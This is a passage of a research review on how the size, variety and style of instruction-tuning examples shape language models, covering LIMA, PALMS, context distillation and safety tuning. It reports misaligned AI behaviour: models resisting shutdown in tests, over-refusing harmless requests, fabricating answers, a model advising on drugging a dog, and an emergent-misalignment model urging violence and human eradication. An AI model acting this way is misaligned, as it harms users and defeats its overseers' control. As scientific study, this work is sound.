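One method sorts instructions by verb and object, such as "describe history", and counts each pair. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 15,000 instructions that a language model had invented to match texts from the web and Wikipedia, so the result is evidence about the method, not about hand-written prompts. Even with pairs such as "do know" included, only 8,872 instructions (59%) fitted the format, and the count omits the rest. The method also groups "Write a letter to my bank" with "Write a letter to my dying aunt", although a good reply to the second needs a very different tone. It separates the first from "Draft a note to my bank", which is nearly the same request.

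Lexical variety is a simpler measure. Its most basic form is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a collection grows because common words recur, so researchers can compare sets only after cutting them to the same length. Unusual vocabulary also raises the ratio, whatever the task. A hundred trivia questions about a hundred countries contain many different words, but they are all short factual questions.

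A model can represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts tend to have similar embeddings. The average distance between the embeddings in a set can therefore serve as a measure of variety. It doesn't depend on exact wording, but it can mislead about how many kinds of text the set contains. If half of a set is nearly identical recipes, the other half is nearly identical programming questions, and the two kinds are a distance of 1 apart, then two examples drawn at random differ in kind half the time, so the average distance is 0.5. A set with a hundred equally common kinds, each 0.5 from all the others, has a slightly lower average of 0.495, even though it covers fifty times as many kinds.

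Grouping the embeddings into clusters keeps common subjects such as news from crowding out the rest. Köksal and colleagues divided a large collection of web pages into 10,000 clusters and took the page nearest the centre of each. This makes a collection broader, but the page nearest the centre is also the most typical of its cluster, so the method is least likely to pick unusual examples, which may be the ones that a narrow set lacks.

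Topic labels are easier to read. Kilcher and colleagues used a program that groups texts by words that often occur together, and found 33 topics in OpenAssistant's English messages, from cooking and music to quantum physics. The number depends on the sorting method, because they tried 40 versions and kept the one with the most coherent topics. A list of topics also doesn't show how many messages belong to each or what users want to do with the topic. Requests for a bread recipe, a joke about bread and help with an eating disorder may all get the same label.

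### Comparisons with what users ask

The strongest evidence about coverage comes from comparing writers' prompts with users' prompts. The InstructGPT paper allows this comparison because its datasets mix the two in different proportions. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts in the first training set, whereas customers sent 80% of those in the set used for ranking. OpenAI's labels for the two sets show how the prompts differ.

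| Kind of prompt | First training set (mostly contractors) | Ranking set (mostly customers) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| Ambiguous | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Asks for a moral judgement | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Asks for an opinion | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Answer must come from the supplied text | 27.4% | 19.4% |
| Contains explicit constraints other than safety rules | 25.6% | 26.3% |

Contractors' and customers' prompts differ most clearly in sensitive content. If each group wrote sensitive prompts at the same rate in both sets, contractors invented almost none, while about 9% of customers' prompts were sensitive. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its labels during the project and not every prompt has all of them. OpenAI had chosen these contractors partly for their skill with sensitive material, so they could answer such requests, but they seldom thought of them or perhaps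 didn't want to write them.

Contractors' prompts were also longer than customers', with a median of 324 tokens compared with 67. Many contractor prompts included worked examples, which added length and showed exactly what the answer should look like, whereas customers more often sent a bare request. The first training set therefore over-represented well-specified prompts.

Public collections of research tasks differ from customers' requests in another way, because their creators favour tasks that a program can mark automatically. Köksal and colleagues found only 7 English tasks with outputs averaging more than 50 words among the 1,762 tasks in BIG-bench, and 12 among the 1,613 in Super-NaturalInstructions. By contrast, nearly half of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified asked the model to generate text. Chat made up 8.4%, rewriting 6.6%, classification 3.5% and extracting information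 from a text 1.9%.

These figures count different things, since one task can supply thousands of examples and a customer may want only a one-line slogan. But these differences are too small to explain the shortage of long answers.

Requests from OpenAI's customers are an imperfect standard too. For most of the project, people got access through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which favoured the company's own contacts. The prompts came from a web page for trying out the models, not from finished products. OpenAI also kept at most 200 prompts per user and removed personal information from the training prompts. No Robots divides its examples among tasks in the same main proportions, so it reflects what this early group asked for. The more recent ThoughtTrace conversations are labelled by topic, not by tasks such as rewriting, so they can't show whether the mix of tasks has changed.

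For some kinds of request, researchers have had no usage data to compare with. Parmar and colleagues showed that crowd workers repeated the samples' wording, but could not show how far the workers' questions were from those people ask spontaneously, because they knew of no collection of complex reasoning questions from ordinary life. Logs also depend on what a system can already do. A log from the original GPT-3, for example, would have suggested little demand for plain instructions.

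A model can sometimes handle kinds of request that are rare in its training data. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the largest model could answer questions about code and write a story in French on request, though it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. They chose their example prompts to illustrate this behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred.

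## Experiments that vary the number and variety of examples

Researchers test whether a gap in the examples matters by training the same model on sets meant to differ in only one respect, such as size or the range of prompts, and comparing the answers. In practice, the sets usually differ in other ways too. The best-known such experiment is LIMA, from 2023, and later work has both supported and disputed its conclusion.

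### What went into LIMA

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, most of them from public websites.

| Source | Examples | Average length of reply (tokens) | Share of all reply text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
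| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Because the loss adds up over tokens, an average wikiHow article counted about five times as much as one of the researchers' own answers. The true share for wikiHow is somewhat lower, since the team cut off texts at 2,048 tokens.

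To vary the prompts, the team drew questions from across Stack Exchange's many communities and picked wikiHow articles from 19 categories. To keep the replies uniform, it dropped Stack Exchange answers that referred to other answers or were written in the first person. It also replaced "This article" with "The following answer" at the start of wikiHow articles. It took no replies from Reddit's general question forum, where jokes and sarcasm often win the most votes.

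The first-person filter applied only to Stack Exchange, and LIMA could still write like a forum member. When a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night, LIMA answered that it had used Benadryl to quiet dogs before.

### How well LIMA did

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the April 2023 versions of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. A set 52 times as large can therefore give worse results, but the two sets also differ in writers, style and range of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

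The test may also have favored LIMA. A second group of the paper's authors supplied 230 of the 300 prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the two groups led to shared assumptions that are visible in the data. The prompts were therefore probably more like the training examples than a stranger's requests would be.

To test LIMA on unfamiliar prompts, the researchers took the seven prompts in their sample of 50 that had no related training example and added 13 more. They rated nine of the 20 answers excellent, seven acceptable and four as failures. That is a failure rate of 20%, compared with 12% (six answers) in the original sample of 50. With only 20 answers, however, the true failure rate on unfamiliar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. One of these prompts was a request for a stand-up routine in the style of the comedian George Carlin. LIMA's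 training examples contained nothing like it, but its pretraining data probably included plenty of comedy.

### Variety, quality and quantity

The team ran three further comparisons with a smaller LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five answers to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of variety, Zhou and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 wikiHow articles. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. Stack Exchange prompts take many forms, while every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. But the wikiHow replies are also more than three times as long and are laid out differently, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the sources may differ in ways other than variety.

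Training on filtered Stack Exchange answers instead of unfiltered ones raised the score by 0.5 points. The paper attributes this to quality, but the filter also selected for length and against the first person. Under the grading instructions, only replies that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists to make the information easier to read can receive the top mark. Some of the gain may therefore come from a match between the style of the filtered answers and the grading instructions.

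The team enlarged the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16-fold, and the grades stayed level. The additional examples came from the same source and had passed the same filter, so they mostly added similar requests in the same style. This supports the view that size alone doesn't fix narrow coverage, but it doesn't show that 32,000 examples from sixteen different sources would have failed to help.

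### What a handful of examples changed

LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no multi-turn conversations. In six of ten live conversations, the model failed to follow the request within three exchanges. The team then wrote ten dialogues and edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. It added these 30 to the original examples and trained the model again from its pretrained state.

| | 1,000 examples | With 30 dialogues added |
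|---|---|---|
| Turns judged | 42 | 46 |
| Failures | 15 | 1 |
| Excellent answers | 45.2% | 76.1% |

The new version was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three. If the versions had been equally good, the chance of either one winning all seven untied conversations would have been about 1 in 64. The turn counts overstate the evidence, because an early mistake can spoil later turns. Still, the improvement is large, and the team changed little except coverage in this experiment.

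The evidence on refusals is weaker. With 13 examples of partial or full refusal in its training set, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 potentially sensitive prompts. These included 18 of the 20 prompts without malicious intent, but only six of the ten with it. For instance, LIMA refused to give a celebrity's address but did not detect malice that the user had only implied, as in the question about the dog. The paper reports no version trained without the 13 refusals, so some of the safe answers might have appeared anyway. The test also used only sensitive prompts, so it cannot measure over-refusal of ordinary ones.

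Early versions of LIMA also did poorly when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. In one case shown by Zhou and colleagues, the model was asked to summarise a news report in bullet points but continued the report instead, as its pretraining would suggest. In another, it was asked for a marketing plan with five named parts and wrote a plan with different parts. They then added six training examples with structural requirements, such as a product page with sections on highlights and use. The retrained model produced the bullet points and followed the five headings, although none of its examples was a marketing plan. Zhou and colleagues call the improvement great but give no score, and they tested only a few such prompts.

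### Is fine-tuning only about style?

Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, their claim that a model's abilities come from pretraining and its format from later training. If they are right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

The dialogues and the six structured examples fit this hypothesis well. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to understand follow-up questions from nothing, so they must mostly have brought out an ability it already had. But the hypothesis also implies that a larger set would add little, and LIMA's evidence for this came from judgements of helpfulness, which may miss improvements in accuracy.

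*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong, including mathematics, coding and questions that require several facts. Scores kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, roughly following a power law. In mathematics, a handful of examples gave the answers the right form, but many more were needed to raise accuracy as far as it would go. This suggests that improving a model's reasoning takes more examples than teaching it a style.

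In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same distinction in individual tokens. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before its final answer. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems, and at each token they checked whether a smaller model, given the same preceding text, would have chosen the same token. The mismatch rate is the share of tokens on which the two models disagree.

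For ordinary assistants, the mismatch with a model that has only been pretrained shrinks as the answer grows longer and then stays low. Once the answer is under way, the pretrained model would mostly continue it the same way. By contrast, the reasoning model's mismatch with small non-reasoning models falls to about 0.2 early in the answer, then rises again and settles around 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

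The smaller models in the comparison had only 1.5 billion parameters. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a reasoning model of that size trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one throughout.

It is less clear whether the mismatches are a matter of style. Many fell on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", mostly at the start of a sentence. Although these look like mannerisms, a model that writes "wait" goes on to check its work, which it might not do after writing "so". In a further experiment, the large model wrote the opening of sentences and a weaker model usually finished them. The pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four sets of difficult problems. A habit of phrasing can therefore affect whether the answer is right, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that format is separate from capability.

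### A million examples, few or many instructions

In *LIMA*, varying the prompts also meant changing the replies, the subjects and the writers. *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids this by inventing a task simple enough to control completely. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must apply it to the first match in a given text. For example, applying "replace *iss* with *art*" to *mississippi* gives *martissippi*.

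In one experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch, each on a million examples, and varied only the number of rules the examples covered. With 100 rules, each rule appeared in 10,000 examples, while with 100,000 rules, each appeared in ten. They tested each model on 100,000 examples whose rules it had never seen.

Models trained on fewer than 300 replacement rules failed on new ones, no matter how many examples of each rule the training data contained. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded even with few examples of each, and accuracy rose steeply at around 400 rules. Below that threshold, a model could learn the replacements in its training data without learning how to follow a replacement rule.

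In a second version of the task, some rules had no match in the text, and the right answer in those cases was to return the text unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned everything unchanged. This was correct whenever the rule didn't apply, so a test with many such cases would have overstated their ability.

Having many rules wasn't enough if they were too alike. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiments, limited the strings to three families: repeated letters (*aaabbb*), repeated patterns (*abcabc*) and mirrored patterns (*abccba*). The models were trained only on long repetitions and tested on shorter ones. Training on any one family failed completely, and so did combining repeated letters with repeated patterns. A mixture of all three gave high accuracy with 5,000 rules, but 500 were too few. For a dialogue system, a family might correspond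 to a type of task, so thousands of trivia questions would count as one family.

The texts had to vary too. The next table shows accuracy on new rules, with texts in which the string to be replaced appeared between one and 20 times.

| Matches in each training text | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| Always 10 | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 62% | 94% | 94% |

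With varied texts, 500 rules did almost as well as 2,000 rules with a single match each. So varying one part of the prompt can partly make up for a lack of variety in another.

Real example sets are uneven, with many examples of some tasks and few of others. When Zhang and colleagues made their sets uneven, accuracy barely fell for models trained on 10,000 or more rules but fell sharply for those trained on 1,000. They attribute the sharp drop to having too few effective rules, since rules with less than 0.1% of the examples contribute little. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the main result, because a rule with 0.1% of a million examples still appears 1,000 times, while other models learned from rules that appeared about ten times each.

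These thresholds don't apply to chatbots. The small models had no pretraining and had to learn what a replacement is from the examples, whereas LIMA had already learned from pretraining what a list or a conversation looks like. This probably explains why six examples could be enough for LIMA when 300 rules were too few for the small models.

### The same idea in real language models

Pretrained models can already replace strings, so the team needed a harder task for them. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), the first paper in the series, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to replace a word in a sentence with an encrypted version of another word. Every training set had 40,000 examples, but the number of different instructions varied. With few instructions, the model again got only the "leave it unchanged" cases right. Its accuracy on the others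 improved as the number of instructions grew, so the model still needed variety to learn this task despite its pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues then used ordinary fine-tuning data, training a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on 20,000 programming examples and replacing some of them with general requests from Alpaca. With 2,000 replacements, the average score on programming tests rose from 64.2 to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 of a model trained on 75,000 programming examples. With 5,000, it fell back to 64.5. Nearly all of the 2.9-point gain came from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, and a stricter version of it, while scores on the other main test hardly changed.

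For a general-purpose model, they started with UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and added either more UltraInteract problems or broader requests from the Alpaca or OpenOrca datasets. The table gives the average score over all tests, the score on tests of following instructions precisely, and the average over the remaining tests.

| Training set | All tests | Following instructions | All other tests |
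|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 Alpaca | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract | 40.4 | 22.0 | 50.4 |
| 40,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 Alpaca | 40.6 | 31.9 | 47.9 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

At 20,000 examples, a broader mixture improved scores on every measure. Much of the overall gain came from better instruction following, which did not improve with four times as many reasoning problems. On the other tests, adding more reasoning problems also helped, and training on 80,000 of them gave about the same score as training on 20,000 examples that were half Alpaca. At 60,000 examples, adding Alpaca raised the overall average by only 0.2 points and lowered the score on the other tests. Variety therefore helps most where the original set has a gap,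 and its benefit depends on what the developer adds.

Language models wrote the replies in Alpaca and the programming set, so these results concern coverage rather than the effect of writing replies by hand. They suggest that a hand-written set limited to a few tasks would have the same weakness, but the experiments don't test one.

### Varied prompts and varied replies

Every prompt in the string task has exactly one right reply, so the experiments show why prompts should vary but not whether replies should. LIMA's replies were deliberately uniform, but the paper gives no figures for the early experiments behind that choice. A request for a story or a cat's name has no single right answer, and uniform replies to such requests have a drawback that accuracy tests can't detect.

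Klypa and Cherednichenko measured this loss of variety in six models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The table extends their overlap scores beyond Mistral and short prompts to the other five models and to stories. Higher scores again mean less variety. TOFU is their name for focal loss combined with GEM.

| Model | Short prompts: before | Ordinary loss | TOFU | Stories: before | Ordinary loss | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
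| Mistral 12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 | 11.5 | 22.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 22.3 | 12.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17.6 | 46.6 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning increased the overlap in 11 of the 12 comparisons, on average from 16 to 44 for short prompts and from 14 to 23 for stories. The exception was Qwen 3, which had already been through other training and kept producing step-by-step reasoning when it should have been telling a story. Because the increase appeared in models from different developers, the loss of variety is unlikely to be specific to one model.

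Some of the variety that disappeared was of little use, because disjointed text counts as varied when it overlaps little with other disjointed text. On stories, a language model acting as judge rated Mistral's answers 3.9 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 4.8 after it. Low overlap can also come with worse answers. For example, λ-PR, another alternative loss, cut Mistral's overlap on stories to 3.7 but also cut quality to 2.5. TOFU kept most of the original variety and most of the improvement from fine-tuning, with a quality rating of 4.6.

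TOFU multiplies each correction from GEM by a factor that depends on p, the probability the model gives to the token in the example:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

With γ = 2, the factor is 0.03 for a token to which the model gives a probability of 90%, 1.22 for one at 10% and 1.07 for one at 1%, so it is largest for moderately surprising tokens. The factor uses the model's original probabilities because GEM's version makes unlikely tokens even less likely, which would give the hardest tokens too much weight.

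The change also affected reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the ordinary loss solved 81.7% of problems in at least one of several attempts, with an average success rate of 60.1%. With TOFU, it solved 88.0% of problems at least once, but its average success rate was only 46.8%. Someone who can check several answers may prefer the TOFU model, but someone who asks only once would not.

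### Which stage of training narrows the replies

Finished assistants have usually been through more than supervised fine-tuning, so the sameness of their replies may not come from the example replies. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) traced the loss of variety through the training stages of two OLMo models, whose developers publish a copy after each stage. They had each model write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit forum, and compared these with 50 human stories. To keep the pretrained models on task, they supplied the first 20 tokens of a human story each time.

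Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety, but the next stage, direct preference optimisation, reduced it more. This method trains a model on choices between pairs of answers without first building a reward model. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, had little effect. After all the training, individual stories looked more like plausible human writing, but as a group they covered less of the range of stories that people had written.

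Improving the examples would therefore address only part of the problem in a finished system. The study covers two related models and one kind of writing. It doesn't compare different sets of examples, so it can't show how much variety a better set would preserve.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried a remedy that requires no further training. The finished model narrows the next token to a list of likely candidates, and the choice among them then gives equal weight to the finished model and the pretrained model. Across all the prompts together, this increased variety in all five models without lowering the measure of quality. Within individual prompts, it increased variety in every model except Llama 3.1, which had lost the least variety before the remedy was applied. Each answer takes more computation because the method runs two models at once.

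### Style and topic in users' messages

Prompts can also vary in style, since people may ask for the same thing politely, in slang or in two words. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) compared variety of style with variety of topic. They had a language model write conversations between customers and a booking assistant. For some sets they specified the customer's style, such as formal, abrupt or aggressive, and for others they specified details of the topic, such as the destination or the number of travellers.

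Two small models were trained on 1,000 conversations of each kind to identify what a customer wants. For "Can I change my flight?", the right label would be a change of booking. The table shows the models' accuracy on messages from real users of a travel company's system and on a public dataset.

| Variety specified | Llama, company data | Llama, public data | DistilRoBERTa, company data | DistilRoBERTa, public data |
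|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Style | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| Both | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |

Style variety helped in all four cases, most for Llama on the company's data, where the gain was 9.1 points. Topic variety helped Llama and harmed DistilRoBERTa. But much of what the researchers called topic was just different names and numbers. A message about three travellers to Rome is the same kind of request as one about two travellers to Oslo, so the experiment doesn't show that style matters more than covering new kinds of request.

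In a further test, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a model on machine-written messages for two of the labels and human messages for the rest. Its average F1 score on those two labels was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when all the training messages were machine-written. The researchers infer that the model had learned to recognise the machine's style instead of the customer's intention, and so missed the same requests when real people made them.

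All of this concerns labels for users' messages, not an assistant's replies. A system could learn a similar shortcut from a set of example replies. If every request for medical advice in the set is formal and carefully punctuated, the system may learn to give careful medical answers only to people who write that way. To test this, an experiment would need to keep the replies fixed and vary how the writers phrase the prompts.

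## Experiments in which a few chosen examples change what the system says

A small set of example replies covers few requests, but it can still change a model's answers to many others. How those answers change depends on the opinions the examples express, the character they suggest, what they refuse and how confidently they state facts.

### Eighty answers written to a set of positions

Before building InstructGPT, OpenAI tested whether a small set of hand-written answers could change what GPT-3 says. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned the model on 80 questions and answers. They first chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down a position on each, with a reason. For example, the model should not diagnose illness or prescribe treatment, partly because practising medicine without a licence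 is illegal. It should treat standards of beauty and likeability as subjective, and it should stay nonpartisan on politics unless human rights or the law are at stake. Solaiman and Dennison based the positions on US law and international human rights law, the viewpoint they felt able to model, and they don't claim that it suits every culture.

Only ten of the 80 questions were about sensitive topics the model had handled badly. The other 70 covered broad subjects such as science and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. For each of the ten, the researchers wrote an outline based on their positions, and a professional writer turned it into an answer. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. The guidelines specified an encyclopaedic style without the first person, anecdotes, feelings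 or contractions, so the model learned a style as well as opinions from the examples.

The choice of writer seems to have mattered. At first, one of the researchers wrote the examples herself. The model's answers were no better than her samples and tended to be more biased, so the team hired a professional. Solaiman and Dennison mention this but did not investigate it further.

They tested the models on 40 new questions, five per category. People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the intended position. These are the average ratings for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

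| Category | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

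When asked "Who is the most beautiful person?", the original model described an old man who has grandchildren and is still healthy, wealthy and wise. The fine-tuned model answered that it depends on who you ask. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged doctors' training, while the fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor.

The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the effect reached well beyond the examples, but it varied by category. Of the five sensitive examples the paper prints, two are about being likeable or beautiful, which belong to the category with the largest gain. None is about sex or terrorism, where the gains were smallest. Coverage may therefore have mattered even here, although five examples are too few to establish it.

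Solaiman and Dennison repeated the experiment on eight sizes of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters. Larger fine-tuned models received higher ratings, and the largest had the greatest drop in toxicity, as scored by a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Small models sometimes got worse on particular measures. When the researchers had each model complete sentences about Muslims, fine-tuning changed the most common descriptive word from "numberless" to "Isil" in the 760-million-parameter model, and from "Brotherhood" to "terrorism" in the smallest. A single word per model is weak evidence, but it fits the trend. The largest model lost little ability, scoring within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge.

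To check whether any good writing would have had the same effect, the researchers trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. At the largest size, the control model's toxicity was between those of the original and the fine-tuned model. But the passages were not answers to questions, so they differed from the 80 examples in format as well as in opinions. The researchers suggest that a set written to the opposite positions would be a better control. They don't report results for a model trained on the 70 broad answers alone, which would have shown how much the ten sensitive ones contributed.

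Solaiman and Dennison's explanation is that the examples brought out attitudes already present in GPT-3's pretraining text. If so, the method may work poorly for cultures with little text in that data. It also depends on the people involved, and *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that developers must consider the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and raters. The paper says the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, whereas Solaiman and Dennison call it relatively cheap. Writing eighty answers does cost less than training a new model, but they concede that it would be difficult to write a set for each of the many cultures that use a model.

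### Fourteen conversations and the character they left open

Later in 2021, Anthropic used even fewer hand-written examples to define an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a system that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Two of them quickly wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They did this before they had designed any tests.

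At first, the team didn't train on the conversations. It placed them in front of each user's message, so that the model continued the text in the same manner. This takes up space and computation every time, so the team then trained models to behave as if the conversations were there, a method it called context distillation. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the 14 conversations, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The loss falls as the model in training, without the conversations in its context, comes to predict text as the original model does with them.

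Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference from ordinary fine-tuning with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64. They found that, with very little data, putting the examples in the prompt could work better than fine-tuning on them. The results for these 14 conversations may therefore not hold for supervised fine-tuning on the same text.

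None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but models given them often avoided harmful behaviour. These models were also better at choosing the less harmful of two replies in about 50 test items, and larger models benefited more. The conversations also made the models' text less toxic. When the opening text was toxic, a larger reduction appeared only in models of about 12 billion parameters or more. The smallest models got worse at programming when given the conversations, while the two largest improved.

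The number of conversations made some difference, since crowd workers seemed less keen on a version with only one. They preferred the full version to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. The researchers wrote the test items themselves, and the scores didn't always match what they saw in use. For example, the models scored best on honesty but made things up when people talked to them.

In the essay *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this approach left the assistant's character badly underspecified. The examples established that it was polite and useful, but little about who it was or what it cared about. Models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about language models. This is also a coverage problem, but the gap is in the assistant's personality rather than in the kinds of request covered.

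In the discussion that followed, one commenter agreed with this central point but thought the essay underrated Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. In Claude's training, answers are checked against a description of a character with many traits, which might explain why Claude seemed more coherent than other assistants. The same commenter doubted that a model simply becomes the character its developers describe. For example, some models say they wouldn't resist being shut down, but do resist in tests.

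Another objection was that developers have a reason to keep the description sparse, because they feel entitled to remove obviously bad behaviour but less entitled to decide what kind of person should talk to everybody. Kind (2025) replied in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people also lack a single fixed character, since improvising actors, for example, speak as several. That makes an incomplete character less peculiar to machines, but it doesn't address the worry about where a model gets the missing traits.

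In the same discussion, nostalgebraist proposed writing a full character and letting helpfulness and refusals follow from it, which should make refusals easier to predict. To test whether coherence matters, a commenter suggested training a model to answer consistently with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote and seeing whether problems found in invented characters disappear. Anthropic moved towards fuller descriptions. Willison (2026) recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its core values, and that Amanda Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. A description differs from example replies, however, and none of these arguments is based on a controlled comparison between a sparse character and a full one.

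### Refusals and unfamiliar facts

A more obvious way to make a model safer is to train it on example refusals. LIMA's 13 refusals were too few to test this properly. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on a general set of examples mixed with different numbers of safe replies to harmful requests. Adding a few hundred of these replies, about 3% of the set, made the models substantially safer without much effect on standard tests of ability.

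Adding more safe replies made the models over-refuse, turning down harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A language model wrote these replies, so the result concerns the proportion of refusals in the set, not who wrote them. More examples of one kind reinforce a behavior, but they don't teach the model when it stops applying. To teach that, the set would also need harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers.

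Example replies can also teach a model to be wrongly confident. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, and varied the share of unfamiliar facts in its training set. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could answer before. Stopping training early prevented much of this increase in errors.

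One explanation is that such an example teaches the model to guess as well as teaching it a fact. The writer knows the answer, but nothing the model has learned favors that answer over others, and the loss still falls when the model gives it confidently. Many such examples may train the model to answer even when it hasn't learned the relevant facts. The questions in this experiment came from a database of facts, but hand-written replies could have the same effect. The guidelines for PALMS, for instance, told writers to look up details on the internet where necessary, which makes a reply more accurate but also more likely to contain something the model hasn't learned.

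### Insecure code and harmful advice

Training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's general behaviour in surprising ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which already behaved as a safe assistant, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The new model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for the eradication of humanity.

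Such answers made up only 20% of the model's replies to eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of its replies to a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The experiment shows that a narrow set of examples can affect replies to questions outside that set, but it provides no direct evidence about writers, because the examples were not hand-written replies of the kind used to train assistants.

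A control experiment used nearly the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it as teaching material for a security course. A model trained on these examples mostly gave normal answers to other questions. Since the code had hardly changed, the harm must have depended on what the exchange implied about the assistant. The assistant in the original examples gave users dangerous code without warning them, whereas here it did what they had asked.
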